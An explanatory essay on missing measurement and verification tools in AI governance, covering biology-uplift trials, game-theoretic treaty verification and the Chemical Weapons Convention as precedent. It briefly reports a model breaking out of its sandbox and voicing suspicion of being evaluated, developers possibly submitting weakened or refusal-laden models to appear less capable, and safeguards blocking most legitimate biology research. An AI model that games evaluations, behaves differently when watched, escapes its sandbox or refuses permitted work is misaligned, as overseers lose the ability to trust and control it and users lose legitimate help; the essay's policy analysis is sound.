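# Missing measurement and verification tools as a bottleneck in AI governance

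## What AI rules need to measure and check

AI governance consists of the processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes statutes, treaties and the promises companies make about their own products. Binding limits on the most capable systems remain rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) links a "shortage of rules on AI and verification of compliance" to weaker safety practice at AI companies and to blunt measures such as American controls on chip exports to more than a dozen countries.

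Governments may have set few limits on AI because they value the industry's growth, or fear that a rival will pull ahead while they hold back. A competing explanation is that nobody can yet measure what a limit would restrict, or check that others obey it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses the term "technical AI governance" for the analysis and tools that would make this possible, and reports that the tools for carrying out governance proposals are often lacking. One of its examples is watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Policymakers in several jurisdictions have taken up the idea, but it is unclear whether current methods can do what they want.

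### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts months. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer users. Both training and running use computing power, or compute, which is measured in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Some laws impose duties above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, partly because counting operations is easier than measuring danger.

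An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It becomes a validated evaluation once someone has shown that it measures the thing lawmakers want to limit, and with what error. A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement against which an inspector can judge compliance. Verification means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping to a rule. Alignment is whether a system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. It resists certification because good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, as OpenAI, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concedes. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.)

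### Five steps to an enforceable rule

To set an enforceable limit, lawmakers need a goal, a measurable proxy for it, a way to measure the proxy, a check that works against people who try to cheat, and a response to violations. Drink-driving law has all five, and it is a useful comparison for a rule banning developers from releasing models that give novices serious help with biological weapons.

| Step | Drink-driving law | AI release rule |
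|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer deaths on the road | No increase in the number of people able to make a biological weapon |
| Proxy | Alcohol in the blood | How much better novices do at a related task with the model than without it |
| Method | Breath or blood test with a known error | A trial that compares two groups of novices |
| Check | Roadside stops; in many countries refusal is an offence | Outside testers with access to the model that the developer will release |
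| Response | Fine, loss of licence | Block on release, fine, withdrawal |

The AI rule lacks a measurement method. No validated evaluation exists of how much AI helps novices, and without one the proxy also remains open to dispute.

Few people dispute the goal, but its wording matters. The system card for OpenAI's *chatgpt agent* describes a model that "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The word "novice" narrows the goal. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A release test that covered only novices would miss the help that trained people get.

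Researchers cannot watch novices build a weapon, so they measure "uplift" on stand-in tasks. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation, says a real attacker has to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She calls the end-to-end risk "really hard to test", which leaves evaluators with results for individual stages.

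Regulators' conclusions about a model's risk can depend on which study they use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Those with access to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading LLMs. Four of the 77 people in that group (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76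 who had only the internet (6.6%).

Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at a doubling of novices' performance. The models exceed it on the computer tasks, where even the low end of the interval is above two. In the laboratory, the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both a three-quarters drop in novices' success and more than a doubling, so the regulator could not tell whether the models exceed the threshold there.

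The laboratory trial was too small because novices failed far more often than planned. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 novices in each group, about four times as many as the trial had. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, however, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group reached the step. Hong and colleagues note that experts have no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice, so lawmakers could not take a threshold from them either.

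Two later analyses, both with authors at the biosecurity group SecureBio, help assess which test is closer to the truth. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. If so, good written advice removes more of the obstacle than the laboratory result suggests. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. On one task, 60 people in the LLM group had ordered materials, but only 29 used the right components and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. When the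 results of an eight-week trial appear six months later, developers have therefore already replaced the models it tested.

Developers apply versions of the rule to themselves and face the same difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against its capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (a capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers a duty or commitment). The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic calls notable, and 0.58 on a virology question test where experts average 0.221. Another test checks whether a model can design DNA that evades screening at gene-synthesis companies, but Anthropic doubts that its scores track biological success. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic concluded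 that the model "may cross" the threshold.

Reflection, a smaller developer, used a different point of comparison. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it tested whether its model helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 does, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Under this method, each new release raises the baseline for the next. The trial had few participants, one outlier and no laboratory work, so it only weakly supports Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. Even when measurements are better, there may be no clear threshold to compare them with. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have reached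 it.

Protection against cheating on these tests is only partial. A developer could submit a weaker version than the one it plans to release, or leave the model's refusals in place so that it seems ignorant. For that reason, Anthropic took several of its own scores from a version without safeguards. Outside testers need the same access, and some get it by invitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among three organisations that tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model's outputs also expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than those of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

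Legislatures know how to write responses such as bans, fines and withdrawals, and whether to grant those powers is a political choice. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress in 2026, and the draft leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts Nathan Calvin's objection that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar before the executive could block a deployment. Open-weight models leave little room for a late response, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights, and Guerra's team found that removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap.

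### Domestic law and treaties

A government regulating AI at home can demand unreleased models and test records, protect employees who report violations, and punish refusal. But it cannot create a valid test by legal order, so missing evaluations hamper a domestic regulator as much as anyone else.

No one holds such powers between states. Baker and colleagues call the party that must show compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Under a treaty, the Prover may be a government able to hide a data centre. The Verifier must establish that the Prover's declarations about its compute use are true and that no large undeclared uses exist, without exposing weights or data that a rival could steal. Better evaluations would not solve these problems because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an inspector with a perfect set of tests could still have no confidential way to run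 them, or not know that a hidden model exists. Treaty inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as traffic police do, but they depend on others to punish violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), many mechanisms for checking compliance with treaties would also work for domestic regulation, so early work on them could be useful even if no treaty follows.

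### How much the missing tools explain

Some people who blame missing tools claim only that some rules need tools that do not exist. The novice rule is a clear example, though other rules, such as a duty to publish test results, need much less. Others make the stronger claim that missing tools hold back governance as much as a lack of political will does. That is true only if there are a good number of rules that governments would adopt today if they could enforce them.

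The strongest claim for better tools is that they would create the political will to regulate AI. Baker and colleagues describe American and Chinese lawmakers backing away from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. If each side could check the other, restraint would carry less risk, and some of the reluctance ought to fade. This depends largely on whether the fear is sincere. Part of the American evidence is lobbyists arguing that strict safety rules would hand the country's lead to China, and companies that dislike regulation for other reasons have every motive to say so. Verification would ease the fear where it is sincere, but people who use it as an excuse will find other reasons to oppose the rules.

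The rival claim is that political will comes first and tools follow, because governments that badly want a limit will pay for ways to enforce it or accept crude ones. Baker and colleagues themselves cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced quick cooperation, even between enemies. Reuel and colleagues warn that solving every technical problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Public money is already going towards the missing biology tests. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which aims in part to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But funding research is far from accepting a binding limit, and the lab's other aim is faster medical discovery.

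Timing complicates the rival claim, because a crisis can produce political will within weeks, while devices and validated tests take years to develop. Baker and colleagues add that even after a crisis, states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance. Earlier work on these tools could therefore determine whether a rule is workable when governments ask for one.

Two questions help show whether missing tools or missing political will is holding back a particular rule: would governments adopt it if the tool existed, and could it work with today's tools if governments wanted it? If governments would adopt the rule but it couldn't work yet, the obstacle is missing tools. If it could work but governments wouldn't adopt it even with the tool, the obstacle is missing will. If both answers are no, supplying only the tool or only the will would change little.

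For the novice rule, the answer to the question about will depends on the kind of law. A law that let regulators block a model only after proving that it gives novices serious help would fail today, because the trials cannot provide that proof. A precautionary law could work without it. OpenAI took a similar approach with its agent, activating safeguards while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold. Precaution also prevents some useful work. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on the widely available version of Anthropic's November model block most biology research tasks.

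A validated trial would remove the excuse that nobody can tell where the threshold lies, but a majority of legislators would still have to be willing to stop a release that a company wants. Developers' own thresholds are weak evidence of such willingness, since companies can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next.

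## When checking makes an agreement possible: the theory

Two governments can both prefer a limit on AI to an unlimited race and still fail to agree on one. Game theorists study such cases with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries promise to keep their AI training below a cap. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3, because each saves money and runs fewer risks. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it pulls ahead and gets 5, while the other gets 0. Cheating gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival complies, 1 instead of 0 if it cheats), so both cheat and get 1, though both would rather have 3.

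Countries that deal with each other year after year can escape this trap, because a country that cheats now may lose the other side's cooperation later. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), this works only if each side expects to keep dealing with the other, can punish a breach and can detect cheating, which verification lets it do.

### How much detection a deal needs

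A short calculation shows how likely detection must be for an agreement to hold. The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real rivalry. A country's yearly payoff is T if it cheats while its rival complies, R if both comply, and P after the deal collapses. Its patience, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next year's payoff compared with this year's. In any year that it cheats, its rival notices with probability p and, if so, ends the deal for good.

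A year of cheating brings an extra T − R. Detection costs the cheat R − P in every later year. Because a loss one year away counts for d of its size, a loss two years away for d², and so on, the total loss is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Compliance pays when the chance of detection multiplied by this loss is at least as large as the gain:

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the total loss is 18. The table shows the detection rate a deal then needs for three sizes of temptation.

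| Payoff for cheating alone (T) | Extra gain in one year | Detection rate needed | Rate needed if 5% of honest years trigger a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.67 | More than 1 |
| 25 | 22 | More than 1 | More than 1 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no detector is good enough at T = 25. Whenever T is above 21, a country gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will find out.

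The calculation assumes that both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, that the gain from cheating is the same each year, and that the rival always responds by permanently ending the deal one year later. All columns except the last also assume that the detector never flags an honest country. A false alarm ends a deal that both sides were keeping, so compliance is worth less and a cheater has less to lose. If f is the yearly chance of a false alarm, the requirement becomes p ≥ f + (T − R)(1 − d(1 − f)) / (d(R − P)). A 5% false alarm rate is enough to rule out the deal at T = 15.

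Inspections can also help by making cheating less rewarding. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for how inspections affect both the chance of detection and the value of evasion. For example, a country that has to scatter its chips among small sites to hide them would probably train AI models more slowly. If that cut T from 25 to 15, a deal would become possible with a detection rate of 0.67.

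Faster checking and response can also make an agreement possible. Suppose the cheat's gains build up evenly through the year, and the rival can check and respond about every five weeks instead of once a year. Then a 12% chance of detection in each period, or about 71% over a year, is enough even at T = 25. Harack and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that fairly impatient countries can cooperate if they interact often. But if the whole gain arrives at once, a faster response does not help.

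### Transparency and security

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but in practice a country chooses how much to show its rivals, and showing more can be dangerous. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models that choice. One state may secretly build weapons. The other can respond with war or a build-up of its own, or offer concessions in return for restraint. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If it refuses, its rival has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Allowing inspectors and overflights raises the chance of detection, but may also reveal which bases are weak or which officers are disloyal.

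Any deal then has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal. Transparency therefore sets a minimum level of openness and security sets a maximum, and if the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Suppose deterrence takes a 60% chance of detection, but inspections that achieve more than 40% reveal enough about air defences to invite an attack. No level of inspection would then meet both requirements, and sending more inspectors would only add to the danger. A method that detects as much while revealing less would raise the maximum.

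An agreement needs more monitoring when a state could arm quickly, or when the weapons would matter more, are small, or resemble civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. States can accept less monitoring when the inspected activity takes place alongside other secrets. Checking a ban on producing nuclear material would require visits to a few large plants, whereas checking a ban on turning the material into bombs might require visits to many military bases.

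Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In their model, a state that sees its rival arming under a perfectly monitored deal responds just as fast as it would have without a deal, so cheating brings no head start. In the example above, the cheat gains a year's lead over a rival that has stood still, which is why even certain detection was not enough at T = 25. Coe and Vaynman's result therefore depends on each state keeping its ability to respond while it complies. A country that dissolved its training teams under an AI cap would not meet that condition.

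Their historical evidence fits the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production, so limits needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of mobile missiles that satellites could not reliably track. American negotiators had found a sensor for one production site that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

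Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but a government with no weapons to hide may still refuse inspection because it fears the inspectors.

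Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. They judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who oppose a treaty have reason to exaggerate the danger of inspections.

### Proving a negative

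A country can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Inspectors can check a declared data centre, but visiting every declared site would not rule out an undeclared one.

They describe three partial answers. Treaties can rely on declarations containing specific claims that inspectors can test. Inspectors can search separately for omissions and inconsistencies, which also deters concealment. And where an activity depends on a limited resource, inspectors can account for the total supply. If a country has 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors can establish how 95,000 are being used, at most 5,000 are available for hidden work. This works only if the total is right, and Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make the count misleading.

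Researchers disagree about whether any inspection could have proved that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that one could have, pointing out that the Iraq Survey Group established this at modest cost when it searched the country after the 2003 invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that inspectors can settle the question with enough access, though they may need as much access as an occupation provides.

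### What happens after detection

The worked example assumed that the rival always responds to cheating. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this response was the weak point of arms control. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He raised the problem with a wider audience in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

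*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé expected the response to a detected violation to be weak, because world opinion forgets quickly and the injured country may have other policies it does not want to jeopardise. In the example, if the rival acts on only half of the violations it detects, the detection rate needed at T = 5 doubles to 0.22, and a deal at T = 15 becomes impossible.

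Iklé also separated restorative responses, which bring back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty, from punitive ones, which go further. A purely restorative response lets the cheat play "heads you lose, tails we're even". Ending the deal in the example is restorative, since both sides go back to racing and get 1. If the injured country instead pushed the cheat's payoff down to 0 permanently, the deal that was impossible at T = 25 would work with a detection rate of about 0.81. But Iklé wrote that a country that punishes a cheat must be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a fiercer arms race, and a cheat may bet that it will not.

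Forty years later, Roberts found grounds for both optimism and pessimism. Governments had created specialised bodies to handle violations, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions had played a real part in moving North Korea during its nuclear crisis. But treaties with many members had created a new problem, because states that a breach does not threaten have little reason to punish it. Middle Eastern governments, for instance, showed little interest in North Korea's violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is American and sceptical of arms control, still maintains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

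Responses to violations might be even weaker under AI treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute among NATO members and China, and assumes pessimistically that no signatory can halt another's AI development. Under that assumption, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. How much reputation matters depends partly on whether countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which Finke regards as uncertain.

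### Unverified treaties and insincere demands

One objection to the theory is that states have signed treaties with no means of checking compliance, including the ban on biological weapons. Harack and colleagues answer that the great powers accepted that treaty unverified partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The formula requires little detection when the gain from cheating is small. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), supports a similar standard, that verification is good enough if it reveals militarily significant violations in time to respond.

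This answer can make the theory untestable. If analysts judge the stakes low because a state signed without inspections, no unverified treaty could count against the theory. They need evidence from before the signing that governments thought the stakes were low. Vaynman offers a different explanation in her book *Enemies in Agreement*. During political uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge by signing lightly monitored agreements, while rivals that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. On her account, two treaties with similar stakes could have very different inspections.

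A second objection is that governments sometimes demand verification to avoid a treaty. SIPRI describes proposals that each superpower made knowing the other would refuse, a tactic one historian called "onus-shifting". In the talks on strategic weapons that ended in 1972, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known the condition had little chance. Such tactics carry little political risk because, as *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* observes, the public tolerates long arguments about the details of inspection.

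Offering to meet a demand for verification is one way to test whether it is sincere. In the missile talks of the 1980s, American officials proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and later concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They then agreed to narrower ones, so they did want a treaty despite their unworkable opening demand. SIPRI likewise cautions that most negotiations involved genuine concerns about verification as well as posturing.

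Some governments may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to prevent war. A government that expects to win a race may prefer racing to mutual restraint, and it would then refuse to sign however reliably cheating could be detected. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, and that an agreement could make this possible. But the weaker side would have to accept its inferiority in writing, and it will do that only if it also expects to lose the race.

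### AI and the decisive breach

In theory, an agreement is hardest to sustain when one successful breach could settle the contest. A country that expects a secretly trained system to give it a lasting lead does not care much about losing future cooperation, so inspectors would have to catch the breach before it succeeds.

Suppose a secret training run takes six months. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing it each month, it has a 53% chance of finishing undetected. If they have a 30% chance, that falls to 12%. Under the earlier payoffs, permanent compliance is worth 30 and a collapsed deal is worth 10. Cheating is then better than complying if a decisive win is worth more than about 48 with 10% monthly detection, or about 180 with 30%. This assumes that detection stops the run. If the cheat can finish training anyway, as in Finke's scenario, even perfect detection only warns the rival,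 which must then catch up.

The theory also suggests that governments would accept limits on chips and large training runs more easily than limits on how people use finished models, because training needs more equipment and leaves more time to react. Harack and colleagues also prefer to govern these earlier stages, by analogy with agreements that cover coal and steel instead of tanks. As in the nuclear example, a cap that leaves both countries with strong AI should need less inspection than a total ban, because a small breach of a cap would change less.

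Blanket limits should be easier to check than selective ones, but they give up more civilian benefits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In an example Coe and Vaynman give from the interwar years, the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without inspections, but no economy could have done without the vehicles. A ban on all large training runs would likewise be simpler to verify than a ban on only the dangerous ones, but it would also block useful systems.

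Governments will demand more verification if they believe a breach would be more decisive, and nobody yet knows whether a lead in AI would last. Harack and colleagues expect states to require significant certainty that others are complying, because the strategic value of AI may be so high. A government that expects any lead to disappear within months could accept much weaker checks.

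## Chemical weapons: a treaty built around inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for checking a ban inside a civilian industry. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The convention had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

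Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful industrial uses, such as making pesticides, so the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder needs it for a permitted use, such as medicine or farming, and keeps no more than that use requires. Inspectors cannot see a purpose, so negotiators also needed something inspectors could count.

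### Lists, plants and laboratories

The treaty's negotiators settled on lists of chemicals, called schedules, combined with yearly amounts. The schedules determine which plants must report and admit inspectors, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

| Group | Example | A plant must declare production above | Routine inspection is possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams a year in most cases | Any declared amount |
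| Schedule 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 1 tonne (1 kg for the riskiest) | 10 tonnes (10 kg for the riskiest) |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics or as a poison gas | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Governments collect the figures from companies and send them to the OPCW, which checks them by inspecting a selection of plants. According to *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), the negotiators expected inspectors to examine a plant's records, production, storage and shipping, and the inspectorate to compare each country's declaration with trade statistics. The system also covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals, because some have equipment that could make them. Sweden had suggested covering these plants with a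 fourth schedule that listed industrial processes instead of chemicals.

A member that suspects a breach can ask the OPCW's Director-General for a "challenge" inspection of any site, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The host cannot refuse, but it may protect secrets through managed access, which means agreeing with the inspectors on what they see and how. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request that it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. By contrast, an American draft of 1984 would have required a panel of five countries, including both superpowers, to start each inspection.

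If inspectors take samples, the OPCW can send them to laboratories it has designated, which must pass regular proficiency tests to earn and keep that status. In the test described in Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, laboratories have 15 days to identify any suspect compounds in six samples. The organisers know what they put in the samples, but the laboratories have to search for an almost unlimited range of chemicals. Under the rules in OPCW (2026), a laboratory must normally take a test every year and earn at least two As and a B in its last three. One that fails may lose its status. OPCW (2026) also reports that 25 countries nominated 32 laboratories for the 58th round. Of these, a South Korean military laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped mark the results.

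Extending the tests to new substances takes years. The OPCW began exercises on toxins from living things in 2016 and finished its second trial test, on ricin, in March 2026. OPCW (2026) still describes that trial as a step towards an official test.

### What held the treaty up

Negotiators took more than two decades to reach this system, and for most of that time the main obstacles were political. Around 1970, Western governments wanted to ban biological weapons first and said that chemical weapons needed stricter checks. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, is somewhat sceptical of that argument, because armed forces were reluctant to give up chemical weapons. In 1971, states agreed on a biological weapons ban without inspections.

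Japan's 1974 draft treaty would have exempted certain chemicals until governments agreed on how to check them, so the ban would have widened as verification methods improved. The United States and the Soviet Union instead agreed in their own talks that a treaty should ban all chemical weapons from the start. A complete ban was the hardest kind to verify, and they disagreed about how to do it. Western governments wanted compulsory visits by foreign inspectors, whereas the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state mainly to police itself.

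In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of government sites at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Private plants could refuse, because the American constitution bans unreasonable searches. The Soviet Union objected that this would expose its state-owned industry and shelter American companies, so in 1986 the Americans extended the proposed requirement to private firms that supply a government.

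The Soviet position had already begun to shift in 1982, when Moscow accepted regular inspection of stockpile destruction. In March 1987 it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted compulsory challenge inspections. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* called the earlier refusal one of the main obstacles to a total ban.

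Bernauer attributes the reversal mainly to internal change in the socialist countries. Other negotiations support his view, because better chemical detectors could not explain similar Soviet shifts in talks on troops and missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reported such a shift in 1986, in talks about troop movements. In the 1987 talks on medium-range missiles, most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspection came from the Soviet side, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

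New ideas about procedure did help. In 1986 Britain had proposed that a challenged state could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it. Bernauer says this paved the way for the Soviet change. But Moscow soon accepted the American version, which had no such alternatives, so the British compromise cannot have been necessary for Soviet agreement. The United States later softened its demand, and the final treaty provides for managed access.

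Chemical companies supported a treaty once one looked likely. Two months after Shevardnadze's speech, the association representing about 90% of American chemical manufacturing announced its support. It also asked for protection of trade secrets, opposed wider routine inspections and said no routine system could be foolproof. By 1989 the world's chemical industry had jointly declared its support at a conference in Canberra.

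Verification was not the only obstacle left. In 1987 France proposed letting every member keep up to about 2,000 tons of chemical weapons during the ten years allowed for destruction, but withdrew the idea after almost every other delegation objected. In 1989 American officials considered asking permission to keep producing a new type of weapon after the treaty took effect. The United States also wanted to keep the last 2% of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. President George H. W. Bush dropped that condition in May 1991, after the Gulf War. Bernauer records that in 1989 negotiators made progress on the technical annexes but no significant progress on any of the major political issues.

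Chemists did much of the technical work before states reached political agreement. By 1988 Finland had presented its thirteenth research report on sampling and analysis to the Conference on Disarmament (1988), the Geneva body drafting the treaty. If the chemists had started only after Shevardnadze's speech, states would probably have had to sign later or with less idea of whether inspections could work.

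### Trial inspections

From 1988 governments rehearsed inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. By June 1991 they had held more than 40 of these national trials, which helped negotiators estimate how many inspectors a visit needed and how long it would take. Ross and colleagues point out that each country used only its own citizens. The trials could therefore show that a procedure was practical, but not how a plant manager would treat inspectors from a rival state. American and Soviet officials partly filled this gap by visiting each other's facilities. Soviet delegations saw two commercial plants, among other sites, run by AKZO in West Virginia and DuPont in New Jersey.

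The British trials dealt with the hardest case, a challenge inspection at a nuclear weapons site. Cooper, who advised the British delegation, describes the early problems in *Inspections on Request* (1990). Hosts gave access a little at a time, and when inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious.

The British then tried random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could choose any 20% of the bunkers. The hosts' staff covered sensitive features before letting them in, and were checked to make sure they took nothing out of the bunkers. At a factory for nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided a sensitive building into about forty zones and again let the inspectors pick up to 20%. They covered only objects they considered too small to hide anything relevant. The inspectors, one of them a nuclear scientist,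 could not work out what the building was for.

Cooper's claim that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes" ruled out hidden chemical weapons is fair for a large stock but too strong for a small one. If inspectors chose eight of forty zones at random and all the weapons were in one zone, they would have a 20% chance of finding any. The chance rises to 69% if the weapons are spread over five zones and 92% if they are spread over ten. Random access therefore suits a treaty meant to catch militarily significant violations, but works less well if one small cache is enough to do serious harm.

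Britain's procedure needed no new instrument. It eased the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe by giving inspectors a reasonable chance of finding a large stock without showing them the whole site.

### What inspectors found and missed

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons was destroyed in July 2023. Members had declared about 72,000 tonnes, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites.

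Declarations replaced very poor estimates of stockpile size. In 1987 the Soviet Union put its stockpile at no more than 50,000 tonnes, while NATO estimates ran to 300,000 and sometimes 700,000. Bernauer notes that nobody gave a source for the higher figures. By the end of 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union were about to exchange data, the Americans had reportedly cut their estimate to around 50,000.

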